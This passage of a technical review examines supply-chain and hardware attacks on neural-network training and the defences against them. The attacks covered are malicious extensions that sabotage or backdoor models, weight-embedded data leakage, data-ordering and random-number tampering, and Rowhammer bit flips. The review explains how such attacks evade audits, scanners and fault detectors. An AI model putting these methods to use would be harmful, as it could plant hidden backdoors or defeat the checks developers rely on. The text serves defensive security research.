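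The claim about natural variation fits those figures poorly, because in seven of the nine combinations the loss was larger than the standard deviation of the clean runs. For example, the VGG-16 network scored 91.8% ± 0.1 on CIFAR-10 in clean runs and 89.2% after sabotage. Anyone with a few clean runs to compare would see the difference, but a company that trains a large model once has none and might well blame its choice of learning rate. The experiments also used different attack strengths and starting points for different networks and datasets, although the attacker is assumed not to know the network or dataset in advance.

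Other attacks by the extension alone were less subtle. Flipping the signs of 25 carefully chosen weights cut one ImageNet network's accuracy from 89.0% to 0.5%. A narrower attack changed the labels of one cluster of similar images in memory during the last two passes over the data. The finished models then misclassified at least 96% of such images as the attacker wanted, while accuracy on the rest fell by less than one point. In a finished model, a malicious module could also recognise the trigger and change the output directly, without altering the weights, with a success rate of about 99%.

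### What the usual checks examine

Most security checks examine what exists before or after a training run, but AiSpy acts during the run. Data audits can miss small amounts of poisoned data. Two filters found at least 90% of BadNets images on the CIFAR datasets when 2.5% or more of the data was poisoned, but almost none at 0.5% or below. Such filters look for a cluster of unusual examples, which a single poisoned image doesn't form. The sabotage attack leaves no poisoned data for a filter to find.

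A package signature shows who released a package, and a reproducible build shows that the package matches its source code. A malicious extension can pass both checks if its publisher is the attacker. These checks would help more against an impostor or someone who altered a genuine package on its way to the customer.

Malware scanners look for known malicious files and suspicious actions, such as opening a network connection. AiSpy only reads, multiplies and writes numbers, as legitimate extensions do. Rahaman and colleagues ran five scanning tools on it, one with more than 3.6 million signatures, and none flagged it. They concede that this tested only the coverage of existing rules, since they found no public rule set that describes this kind of attack. A vendor could now write a rule for AiSpy, but a rewritten version of AiSpy might evade that rule.

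Inspecting the exported model doesn't reveal the backdoor attack either. The clean and backdoored versions of ResNet-18 had the same number of operations and file size. The paper is less clear about the leak through published weights. It states that the extension adds a small decoder of seven operations to the exported model, then that the exported model has no structural overhead. If the decoder is in the file, counting the operations would expose it.

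Defenders usually have no trusted copy of the graph to compare with the one that actually runs. A runtime merges and rewrites operations to suit the chip, and the result depends on the software versions, the optimisation settings and the hardware. No public registry lists the correct result for each combination.

Monitoring the training run could catch tampering as it happens, but the one method that Rahaman and colleagues tested failed. It used summaries of each model layer's activity and timing, and scored 0.492 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They suggest several stronger methods but did not test them. A trusted layer could limit each extension to the data its job requires, although legitimate extensions need varying and sometimes wide access. An auditor could repeat some training steps on independent software that excludes the suspect extension, since a rerun that included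 it might repeat the tampering. Hardware counters could measure energy use and the traffic between chip and host, because showing the model the same image many times takes extra work, but ordinary fluctuations might hide so small a difference.

The evidence for AiSpy comes from one research group and from fairly small models. The backdoor and sabotage experiments used image classifiers. The two main attacks also need an outside partner. One real compromise the paper cites is a release of LiteLLM, a package for working with language models, that stole credentials. Such a theft is weak evidence that anyone is using malicious code to alter gradients.

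### Training data stored in the weights

A compromised training tool can also leak the training data. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents GradLock, an attack for places such as secure research facilities, where raw data can't be taken out but a trained model can. The victim downloads a convenient toolkit and trains a model with it. The attacker later obtains the finished weights and needs no other contact with the victim.

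The malicious code is in the routine that sets the network's starting weights. It copies some private training images, scaled down to small numbers, into some of the weights in the network's final layers. During training, it blocks the gradients for those weights, so they keep their values while the rest of the network learns to perform its task despite them. The attacker knows where the images are stored and reads them from the weights.

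Kim and colleagues stored 100 images at a time in networks trained on handwritten digits, everyday objects and celebrities' faces. The recovered images were practically identical to the originals, and extraction took less than a second. They also tried three methods that reconstruct training images from a model trained without tampering. On the faces, the reconstructions scored at most 0.21 for similarity, where 1 means identical, and one method took up to 49 hours. Tampering with the training tool therefore greatly helps an attacker who wants a particular person's photograph.

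With room for 146 images, about half of the weights in the affected layer stayed locked, and accuracy fell by only 0.2%. The images remained recognisable after the researchers rounded the weights to eight bits, removed 30% of them or trained the network further, though they lost colour and had visible noise. The method needs spare room in the network, and accuracy fell by more than 7% in networks with deep, narrow final layers. The toolkit therefore has to influence the network's design as well as its starting weights.

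To see whether users would notice, the researchers gave the toolkit to 30 final-year software students as coursework. Only one student identified the malicious code, using an AI code-review tool. The paper reports that 16.7% tried to inspect the code and 93.3% ran it without examination, but these figures can't both be right because they add up to more than 100%. The students knew little about deep learning, and their marks depended on the model's performance, so the result is weak evidence of how a professional team with a review process would do.

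GradLock also assumes that the victim uses the toolkit unmodified, doesn't monitor the size of the gradients, and doesn't use adversarial training or differential privacy, a method that clips gradients and adds noise to limit what a model retains about any one example. Monitoring seems the most promising of these defences, because half of a layer receiving no gradient would be easy to see. Differential privacy might help less than expected, because the images enter the weights directly. Its noise would reach them only if the program added it after GradLock had blocked the gradients.

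The finished weights may also contain clues. Kim and colleagues argue that GradLock leaves few statistical traces. This holds fairly well for the digits and the faces, but on the everyday objects the spread of the weights fell by half, from 0.214 to 0.106. An auditor would need clean models of the same kind to know that 0.106 was unusual. Kim and colleagues also suggest shuffling the order of the weights, which would stop the attacker from finding the images. A simpler check, which they don't test, would be to compare copies of the model saved at the start and end of training. Ordinary training changes nearly every weight, so a large block that hadn't changed would be suspicious.

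## Tampering with data order and random numbers

A supplier can influence training by choosing the order in which the model sees the data, without altering any example, label or gradient. The training rule relies on each batch being a random sample, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues observe in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) that developers rarely test or enforce this.

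### Why the order of clean data matters

Each training step computes its gradient at the weights that the previous step left behind, so swapping two batches changes the gradients themselves. Suppose training starts from weights $w_1$ and takes $N$ small steps with a fixed learning rate $\eta$. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of batch $j$ at the starting weights. Let $H_j$ be the Hessian of the batch there, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. By the time batch $j$ arrives, the earlier batches have moved the weights by about $-\eta\sum_{k<j} g_k$, so its gradient is now about

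$$g_j - \eta H_j \sum_{k<j} g_k$$

Adding up all $N$ steps gives

$$w_{N+1} = w_1 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N} H_j\sum_{k<j} g_k + O(N^3\eta^3)$$

The first sum is the same in any order, but the second depends on the order because it multiplies each batch's Hessian by the gradients of the batches before it.

A model with one weight, $x$, shows how the order of batches affects training. One batch has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, with gradient $x$ and second derivative 1. The other has the loss $2(x-1)^2$, with gradient $4(x-1)$ and second derivative 4. Training starts at $x = 2$ with a learning rate of 0.1. Using the batches in this order moves $x$ from 2 to 1.8 and then to 1.8 − 0.1 × 3.2 = 1.48. The reverse order moves $x$ to 1.6 and then to 1.6 − 0.1 × 1.6 = 1.44.

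The formula predicts the gap exactly because both losses are quadratic and there are only two steps. Its order-independent part is 2 − 0.1 × (2 + 4) = 1.4. The order-dependent term adds 0.01 × 4 × 2 = 0.08 in the first case and 0.01 × 1 × 4 = 0.04 in the second, a difference of 0.04.

A gap of 0.04 is small, but a thousand batches form about half a million pairs, and an attacker can order the batches so that the pairs' effects add up. The formula can't predict the total damage in a real run, because it is accurate only when the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate is small. One pass over CIFAR-10 in batches of 32 takes more than 1,500 steps, far too many for the formula at a learning rate of 0.1.

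### Reordering attacks and their results

Shumailov and colleagues measured the damage on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and AGNews, a collection of news articles. Their attacker controls a component between the stored data and the model, such as the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the software that samples the batches. In the black-box version, the attacker has no access to the model and no advance knowledge of the data. During the first epoch (one full pass over the dataset), the attacker only watches the batches and trains a small substitute model on them. From the second epoch on, the attacker sorts the data by the substitute's losses, for example from lowest to highest. The attacker uses these losses as a proxy for the order-dependent term, which would take a lot of computation to calculate directly.

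The attacker can reorder whole batches or reshuffle individual examples into new batches. The table gives test accuracy with batches of 32, and each range covers four ways of sorting. "Recorded" means the attacker kept reusing the data seen in the first epoch, and "fresh" means the attacker drew the data again every epoch.

| Dataset | No attack | Reordered, recorded | Reordered, fresh | Reshuffled, recorded | Reshuffled, fresh |
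|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78–80% | 89–90% | 26–31% | 11–35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51–54% | 72–75% | 18–31% | 57–62% |
| AGNews | 90.9% | 90–92% | 90–91% | 57–89% | 50–89% |

Reordering whole batches did almost no harm when the data were fresh. The greater harm with recorded data may have had another cause, because replaying recorded images also froze the random crops and rotations that normally vary them at each epoch. The reordered CIFAR-10 models scored over 99% on their training images but less than 80% on test images, which is typical of a model that has memorised a fixed set of images. The experiment had no run with frozen crops and a random order, so it can't separate the effect of reordering from the effect of freezing the crops and rotations.

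Reshuffling was far more destructive. According to the researchers' theory, this is because the attack works better when gradients differ widely, and averaging many examples into a batch evens out the differences. The table understates the harm to the image models because it reports each model's best epoch. With recorded data, the best epoch was the first, before the attack began, and the models did little better than guessing in almost every later epoch. Damage this severe is easy to notice. A developer whose CIFAR-10 model classifies only about 20% of its own training images correctly knows that the run has failed, though not why.

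Brief interference can also have lasting effects. In an attack on only the tenth epoch, the worst ordering, in which each batch held images of a single class, set training back for more than 90 epochs. A milder ordering left accuracy 3% lower at epoch 100.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker also chooses which examples appear in each batch. The attacker computes the gradient that a batch of images with the trigger would produce, then searches the genuine data for a batch with a similar gradient. The weights change almost as if the model had trained on images with the trigger, although the training set contains none.

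The most successful trigger was a flag-like pattern across the whole image. With access to the model, an attacker achieved an average attack success rate of 91% on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 images, compared with over 99% for ordinary poisoned data. The rate fell to 69% with batches of 128. Without access to the model, the attacker achieved 49% to 68%, depending on the batch size. The paper's summary compares 91% with 68%, but these figures come from different batch sizes. The rate without access was 56% for batches of 32. A trigger of nine white lines reached only 34% with access and 18% without it, where guessing gives 10%. Clean accuracy stayed close to that of an untampered model, so a *BadNets*-style test on held-out examples would miss the backdoor.

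Auditing the dataset would not detect any of these attacks, because every example and label is genuine. Counting how often each example appears would reveal the backdoor attack if the attack repeated some examples within an epoch, but would not detect reordering alone. Sorting examples from low to high loss should make the training loss climb during every epoch, and a developer who plots the loss at each step would probably notice.

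Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only about once, so an attacker couldn't watch a whole epoch before starting. The attacker would have to hold back part of the data and sort that, and would also need enough computing power to score it. A rigged random number generator wouldn't be enough by itself, because these attacks depend on what each example contains, and a generator normally has no information about which examples its numbers select.

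*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to fairness. It reports that an adversary can control the gap in a model's performance between groups of people by ordering the data in a single epoch, even when the developer uses a method meant to reduce bias. Such an attack could be harder to notice than a general loss of accuracy, since a developer who checks only overall accuracy might miss it.

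*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who has full access to the model but chooses only the first training examples. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative, and a unit stuck at zero stops learning. The attacker picks each example to push one layer's weights down, so that more units get stuck. Placing 100 chosen examples ahead of the other 59,900 handwritten digits reduced test accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%.

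This is weak evidence of a real effect, because Li and colleagues ran each condition only once and choosing 50 examples did less damage by the end than choosing 20. Adding 200 synthetic images to the training set reduced accuracy much further, to about 86–88% in most conditions. An attacker who can add data therefore has little reason to only reorder it, unless the developer audits the dataset closely.

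### Where the random numbers come from

Training uses random numbers for much more than picking batches. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) traces their use through the whole process. These numbers determine which examples go into the training and test sets, how the program crops or recolours each image, and what the starting weights are. They also control dropout, which switches off random units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Differential privacy needs them to generate noise.

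Prabhu and colleagues cite attacks on several of these uses: backdoors planted through image augmentation, starting weights that slow or spoil learning, and dropout that favours some classes over others. The dropout attack alters the framework's dropout code, so it requires more access than controlling the random numbers would.

Almost all the random numbers used in training come from pseudorandom generators, which are fixed algorithms that turn a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister on CPUs and Philox on GPUs. JAX uses ThreeFry by default and requires the user to supply the seed. NumPy, a numerical library that many other packages depend on, uses PCG64. The seed often comes from the operating system, which gathers randomness from unpredictable events such as keyboard timings. The randomness in a single run can therefore depend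 on the framework, its libraries, the operating system and the chip.

The chip matters most for stochastic rounding, which developers increasingly use to train with low-precision numbers. Suppose a weight of 1.000 can change only in steps of 0.001 and the update is 0.0003. Ordinary rounding always discards the update. Stochastic rounding adds 0.001 with a probability of 30%, so the average change is correct. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rounding error over $n$ additions grows as $\sqrt{n}$ with high probability under stochastic rounding, whereas under ordinary rounding it can grow as $n$.

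Biased random bits would remove that advantage, because the errors would tend in the same direction instead of cancelling. Whoever supplies the bits could therefore influence every rounded gradient. The source of the bits differs between chips. According to El Arar and colleagues, Graphcore's chips use a named generator, while the instructions on recent AMD and Nvidia chips take random bits that the software passes in. Huawei has proposed using the last digits of the data, which would leave no separate generator to tamper with but would give anyone who controls the data some influence over the rounding.

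### Falsified robustness certificates

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tampered with nothing but the generator. Their target was randomised smoothing, a way of certifying that small changes to an input won't alter a classifier's answer. The program adds random noise to the input thousands of times and counts the answers. It then certifies a radius, the size of change that the answer should withstand:

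$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise, $p_A$ is the probability of the most common answer under noise, and $p_B$ is that of the runner-up. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a distance on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is about 0.32 when $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, and about 0.58 when $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$.

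The calculation assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. Dahiya and colleagues altered NumPy's random number generator so that the noise no longer did. In the most effective version, some negative noise values became positive, so the program tested the input mostly on one side and could miss changes on the other. The certificate then overstated how robust the answer was. At the strongest setting, the false radius was up to 81 times the true one in a sample of 500 images, but that maximum probably comes from an image whose true radius was close to zero. A more representative result is that 28% of the images got a radius at least 1.5 times too large.

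The attack by Dahiya and colleagues corrupts the evidence that a developer would use to decide whether a model is safe to deploy, without changing the model's weights. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on image generators that also leaves the weights unchanged but replaces the source of noise when the finished model runs.

The US standards agency NIST publishes a suite of 15 tests for random number generators used in cryptography. The suite missed the tampering partly because it examines the raw bits, which should be half ones and half zeros, rather than the noise that a program makes from them. Only one bit in 64 decides the sign of a noise value. If that bit were always zero, ones would still make up about 49.2% of the stream, but half the noise values would have changed sign.

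Second, a bias this small shows up only in a long sample. NIST recommends at least 100 bits for three of the most relevant tests. For the two mildest settings of the attack, which inflated the radius by up to 18 and 6 times, Dahiya and colleagues found that pass rates fell significantly only with samples of more than 100,000 bits. With a million bits, those tests detected every version of the attack, including the one behind the 81-fold figure.

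The Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether the noise itself follows a bell curve, did better. With 5,000 samples, it detected every version of the two main attacks except the mildest setting of an attack that concentrates the noise near zero. The researchers recommend using several such tests on about 100,000 samples. They also note that NIST's suite takes hours to run, so it can't be run continuously during training.

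Access to the generator is a strong assumption, but there is a precedent. Dahiya and colleagues recount how the US National Security Agency pushed to have a generator called Dual EC included in an official standard. The security company RSA made it the default in its cryptography library, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 confirmed a covert programme to weaken such standards.

### What the Purdue study found and what RNGGuard checks

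Prabhu and colleagues examined 13 frameworks and libraries three years later and found that little had changed. As far as they knew, no developer ran a full set of statistical tests on its random number generators. Most check only that the same seed gives the same numbers, or that the output matches the algorithm. PyTorch has a statistical test, but it covers a module that none of its machine learning functions use.

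Seeding is also inconsistent. Keras, a popular interface to several frameworks, takes its seed from a fixed piece of text by default, and PyTorch falls back on the system clock on 32-bit Windows. TensorFlow Federated, which trains a shared model across many participants' machines, takes the seed for its privacy noise from the server's clock. A participant who could narrow the server's start time to a ten-second window would have only about ten million seeds to try. With the right seed, the participant could subtract the noise and perhaps reconstruct other people's data. These weaknesses already exist in legitimate software, so an attacker could exploit them without inserting anything.

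The researchers' defence, RNGGuard, first scans a framework's source code to find every function that depends on its basic random functions. During training it works in one of two modes. The static mode replaces insecure calls with safer ones, for example by seeding a generator from the operating system or using a cryptographic generator for privacy noise. The dynamic mode tests the numbers as the program produces them and warns if they don't fit the expected distribution.

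In PyTorch, one epoch of ordinary training took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds in static mode and 132 seconds in dynamic mode. With differential privacy, an epoch took 55 seconds unprotected and 571 seconds with full testing. Running the tests alongside training and checking only every tenth sequence reduced that to 108 seconds. Static mode looks practical for many developers, but even the reduced testing almost doubles the training time with differential privacy.

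There is little evidence that RNGGuard catches attacks. Prabhu and colleagues describe one simulated attack, which drew the starting weights from the wrong distribution, and RNGGuard detected it. They also report that a model trained with the secured function reached 21.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 21.09% for an untampered model. Random guessing gives 10%, so both models were poor, and their similar scores are weak evidence that the protection leaves normal training unaffected.

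RNGGuard's runtime tests use only 100 numbers at a time, so they would very likely miss Dahiya and colleagues' mildest attack, which passed a normality test on 5,000 samples. Because the warning threshold is 1%, even a sound generator should trigger about one false alarm in every hundred tests. Testing the distribution also can't reveal a malicious data order, because a shuffled list of 50,000 examples contains each example exactly once however an attacker arranges it.

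Static mode should help against a bad seed or a tampered random function, but it relies on the operating system's randomness being sound. A malicious package in the same process could probably undo its replacements, or reorder the batches after an untampered generator had shuffled them. RNGGuard's protection of random functions in PyTorch also doesn't cover a generator built into a chip for stochastic rounding.

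### Committing to a seed and an order in advance

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. One way to do this is to publish a cryptographic hash of the random seed before training. The hash is a short fingerprint that commits the developer to the seed without revealing it. After the run, the developer gives the seed to an auditor, who checks it against the hash, regenerates the data order and compares it with the order the run used.

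This would expose an attacker who sorts examples by their losses during the run, because nobody could have written down that order beforehand. An attacker who chose the order before the commitment, as Li and colleagues' attacker does by working out the opening examples from the starting weights, would still pass the check. Someone who controlled only the seed could also try many seeds on a small copy of the model and keep the most harmful, although an order found by luck would probably do less damage than a sorted one. The safest seed would come from the auditor or another party outside the supply chain, after the developer had fixed the code and the data.

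The commitment has to cover more than the seed, because the same seed gives a different order if the generator or the numbering of the examples changes. The developer would therefore also need to record the generator's algorithm and version, the numbered list of examples, and the rule for dividing batches among the machines.

An auditor who has all this no longer depends on statistical tests. A pseudorandom generator with a known seed can produce only one sequence, so a trusted copy's output should match the original's bit for bit. Comparing the two would reveal even the mild bias that the normality test missed. Philox makes this check easier because it computes each number by scrambling a counter, so an auditor can regenerate any single number without producing the earlier ones.

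The main gap is that the model may not have received the data in the promised order. A compromised data loader could log the correct order but feed the model a different one. To rule that out, an auditor would have to recompute some of the training steps and compare the resulting weights.

Stochastic rounding makes that comparison harder. El Arar and colleagues explain that AMD and Nvidia chips use different numbers of random bits in each rounding, so identical results aren't guaranteed even if both chips use the same stream of bits.

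Privacy noise needs a separate seed that the developer never publishes, even after training, because anyone who learned it could subtract the noise. The auditor would have to check that seed in confidence.

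## Wrong arithmetic and memory faults in the training hardware

Arithmetic errors in the chip or faults in memory can produce the wrong weights even when a developer has verified the code, the data and the order of the batches. Laboratory experiments show that memory faults alone can plant a backdoor during training. There is much less evidence about faults that a chip's designer builds in.

### How an error reaches the weights

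A hardware fault alters a model most directly by changing a weight in memory. The next training step computes its gradient from the altered weight, so if the change raised the loss, training tends to push the weight back.

Errors in activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next, affect the weights through the gradients. In a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights, the gradient for those weights is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is the signal that backpropagation returns from the next layer. An error in $x$ makes this gradient wrong. An error in $\delta$ does too, and it also spreads to every earlier layer. When many machines split a batch, they average their gradients, so one machine's error reaches every copy of the model.

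The size of the error depends on which bit is wrong. Computers store these numbers in a form of scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent and a string of digits. Flipping a bit in the digits changes the value by at most half, but flipping an exponent bit can multiply it by 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 or far more.

Whether the error lasts depends on whether it repeats in the same direction. Take a model with one weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, so that the best weight is zero and $h$ measures how sharply the loss curves. If the chip adds an error $e_k$ to the gradient at step $k$, the update becomes

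$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha(hw_k + e_k)$$

Each later step multiplies an error's effect by $1-\alpha h$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $h = 1$, only 12% of it remains after 20 steps. Independent random errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ make the weight jitter around its best value with a spread of about $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(2h)}$. This jitter shrinks as the developer lowers the learning rate towards the end of training. A constant error $b$ instead makes the weight settle at $-b/h$, and lowering the learning rate doesn't change that.

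For example, with a learning rate of 0.001 and $h = 1$, random errors of size 1 make the weight jitter by about 0.02, while a constant error of only 0.05 shifts it by 0.05. If the loss is ten times flatter ($h = 0.1$), the jitter grows to 0.07 and the shift to 0.5.

AdamW complicates this because it divides a running average of the gradients by a running measure of their size. If a chip made every gradient 1% too large, the error would almost cancel. To do lasting damage, a small bias has to push consistently in one direction, as it would if an adder always rounded down.

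AdamW also limits the immediate effect of one huge error. With the settings used in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026), a single gradient of any size moves a weight by at most about 3.2 times the learning rate in that step. But the error stays in AdamW's running measure of gradient size, so a gradient 1,000 times too large would at first make later updates about 30 times too small. This effect would take thousands of steps to wear off. Developers reduce the risk by clipping, which scales down any gradient whose overall size exceeds a limit.

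### Backdoors planted through memory faults

The most direct evidence comes from a group at the University of Central Florida and its collaborators, who used Rowhammer, a method in which a program accesses the same rows of a memory chip so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose charge. This can flip bits belonging to another program. If a Rowhammer attack targets a deployed model, as in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), the owner can undo it by reloading the weights. But a temporary fault during training can have a lasting effect, because the model can learn from it.

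Cai, Zhang and Yao, in *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory* (2022), assumed an attacker who runs an ordinary program on the machine that the victim rents. The attacker can't alter the code or the data, doesn't know the training set, and knows only part of the network's design. The attacker's program flips bits in memory to distort the activations of images from one class, and the network learns to associate the distortion with that class. After training, the attacker queries the model to find a small patch that has the same effect when placed on any image.

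The researchers tested this on five image networks: VGG16, AlexNet and SqueezeNet with CIFAR-10, and VGG13 and ResNet-18 with SVHN, a set of house-number photos. All five started from ImageNet weights and trained for ten more epochs. The attack succeeded 99.98% of the time on average. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6% on average and by 2.8% in the worst case. When they searched for a patch on a network trained without faults, the success rate stayed below 25%, so the faults caused most of the effect.

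These faults appear to have been simulated. The researchers examined real memory modules only to learn which bits could flip. On a real machine, the attacker would have to flip bits in the activations of one class, and the paper doesn't explain how an outside program would recognise them. The standard version of the attack flips one bit in each channel of the activations in every batch. With 64 channels, that is about half a million flips over ten epochs of CIFAR-10. The attack still worked when it targeted only a tenth of the batches, but that would require about 50,000 flips.

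The attack in *DeepVenom* (Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2024) needed only 11 to 49 bit flips in a whole run. The victim fine-tunes a public model, that is, trains it further on new data. The attacker knows the starting model and the task, and has a small public sample of the data. With these, the attacker can rehearse the fine-tuning on several local copies and find flips that create a backdoor in all of them. The attacker then makes those flips in the victim's memory at several points in the run, so that later training doesn't erase the backdoor. This again requires an ordinary program on the victim's machine and a rough idea of how far the run has got.

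DeepVenom was tested on real machines with DDR3 and DDR4 memory, using VGG16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on five image datasets. The attack succeeded 97.8% of the time on average and reduced clean accuracy by 0.1%, and the backdoor survived further fine-tuning. These results are good evidence that hardware faults alone can change what a model learns.

It is weaker evidence about training large language models, because the victim trained mainly on CPUs with the weights in main memory, the models were small, and the attacker could rehearse from a known starting point. Error-correcting memory would also make the attack harder. Altenbernd and colleagues explain that the common version corrects one wrong bit and detects two, but can miss three or more.

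Later attacks relax some of these assumptions. *WBP* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who knows the public model but not the victim's task. It reports an average success rate of 99.3% with as few as 11 bit flips, although the attacker can only cause a wrong answer, not choose which one. *Model Poisoning Against Federated Model Adaptation with Chain of Bit-Flips* (2026) uses WBP as its baseline for an attack on federated training, in which many participants adapt a shared model.

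### If the designer builds the fault in

A designer who builds the fault into the chip doesn't need an account on the victim's machine or a memory module with weak cells. The fault can be in the arithmetic units, which error-correcting memory doesn't protect, and it can ship in every chip of that design. The designer can also use other faults, such as making the processor skip instructions. Disturbing a chip's clock or voltage can cause such skips, and its designer has unusually good access to the circuits for both. *DeepBaR* (2024) creates backdoors through skipped instructions and reports higher success rates than DeepVenom.

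But the designer loses the knowledge that made DeepVenom efficient. DeepVenom's list of bits came from rehearsals on the victim's starting model, and a designer can't rehearse on a model that doesn't exist yet. The 2022 attack depends less on particular weights, but a circuit would still have to recognise one class of images in a stream of numbers. A designer could get around this with a partner who loads instructions into the chip later or plants marked training data.

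### Accidental errors as cover

A saboteur could also benefit from accelerators' accidental errors, because an operator who finds a wrong result could attribute it to an ordinary fault. Silent data corruption is a wrong hardware result that raises no error signal, and it can come from manufacturing defects, wear, heat or radiation. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two early estimates of how often it happens. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one event every week or two during Gemini training.

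Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They ran the same training on these servers and on healthy ones. The healthy servers all gave identical results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

Twelve of the 15 servers made errors when the researchers compared individual parts of the network. The worst server produced wrong values almost 3% of the time in one type of computation, and on some servers the errors were more than 100 times the size of the correct values. Yet the error in the gradient was small, at most 5.1% of the size of the true gradient in any step on any server.

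When the researchers trained a language model from scratch, the loss on every faulty server stayed nearly identical to the healthy server's, but the weights drifted away from the healthy server's weights. One server made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights quickly began to drift. The weights drifted at similar rates on most servers, although some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors push a run onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss function then drives the paths apart.

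An auditor therefore can't treat a difference in the final weights as a measure of harm or as proof of sabotage. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model, on question-answering tasks, training on most of the faulty servers changed its answers no more than reordering the training data did. The one serious failure occurred on a server where the loss jumped near the end of a run, and the finished model got every question in that test wrong.

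Altenbernd and colleagues created the faults themselves, which let them vary how often the faults occurred. Their software flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on one Nvidia GPU while it trained LLaMA-style models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. In their first experiment, flipping the bits that store a number's sign and digits had no measurable effect. Flipping the exponent bits that can multiply a value by 256 or 65,536 raised the loss, and flipping higher exponent bits produced invalid numbers.

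More frequent faults did more damage. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model reached a loss of 4.30 both without faults and with faults in one step out of 1,000. The loss was 4.33 with faults in one step out of 100, 4.77 with one in ten, and 7.38 with faults in every step. Faults that lasted longer also did more damage. These results fit the idea that training recovers between isolated errors, but the experiment used large errors, so it doesn't directly test a small, steady bias.

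Altenbernd and colleagues also found that clipping can make one kind of fault worse. If a fault makes the overall size of the gradient infinite, clipping divides by infinity and sets every gradient to zero. The model then learns nothing from that step, and the optimiser updates the weights using only past gradients. In a large run, one faulty chip could waste the work of thousands of others, although a simple check for infinite values would catch the fault.

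### What detectors for accidents can miss

Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector that looks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and then repeats the suspicious step. In runs of 10,000 steps, faults raised the smallest model's loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and the detector brought it back to 3.50. It also restored the two larger models to their normal loss and slowed training by only about 1%. However, the researchers turned the faults off whenever they repeated a step. This is reasonable for an intermittent fault, but a built-in fault could still be active when the step is repeated.

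*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a more elaborate system. The team first studied which errors cause lasting harm in a transformer, the type of network used for most language models. A transformer's attention layers compute queries and keys, which determine how much each piece of text draws on the others. Errors in computing these barely disturbed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Errors elsewhere in the forward computation caused larger jumps in the loss that mostly faded.

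Altenbernd and colleagues had found the forward computation fairly robust. Their result is compatible with that of Xia and colleagues, who corrupted far more values at a time and looked for much smaller differences in the final loss.

TrainSDC computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For other computations, it measures how much the signal grows across selected layers on each machine and compares that growth with the median of the other machines. If either check fails, it repeats the step. It also multiplies the gradients by a large power of two during backpropagation and divides them by the same number before the update. This makes an accidental bit flip more likely to shrink a value than to enlarge it, because larger numbers have more of their exponent bits set to one.

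Xia and colleagues tested the system on two models with the architectures of Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, using six Nvidia A100 GPUs. The system raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps, a rate of 0.061%. One alarm is too few to give a precise rate, but at 0.061% a run of 100,000 steps would have about 60 false alarms. Staff who see that many might repeat the step each time and never investigate the chip.

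The share of faults it detected in the forward computation, its recall, depended on how many values each fault corrupted:

| Values corrupted at once | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.4% | 40.9% |
| 1,000 | 83.9% | 69.2% |
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 78.4% |

TrainSDC caught every fault that directly hit the queries and keys, and missed faults only in computations that it doesn't repeat. Despite these misses, both models finished training very close to their fault-free versions. With the smallest faults, this was largely due to the gradient scaling, which reduced most of the damage even when the researchers used it alone. The low recall is therefore less worrying for accidental faults than it looks.

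Deliberate faults could violate the assumptions behind these methods. Xia and colleagues assume that a fault is transient and won't affect both computations in the same way. A circuit that always gives the same wrong answer for the same inputs would produce two matching fingerprints. Comparing machines also fails if every machine has a chip with the same alteration, because the median then contains the same error.

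Another weakness is that both detectors calibrate their normal range on an early part of the run, so a bias present from the first step would become part of that range. A bias that grew slowly enough might never cause a sudden jump. Scaling the gradients doesn't help against a small proportional error either, since a gradient that is 1% wrong is still 1% wrong after the program multiplies and divides it.

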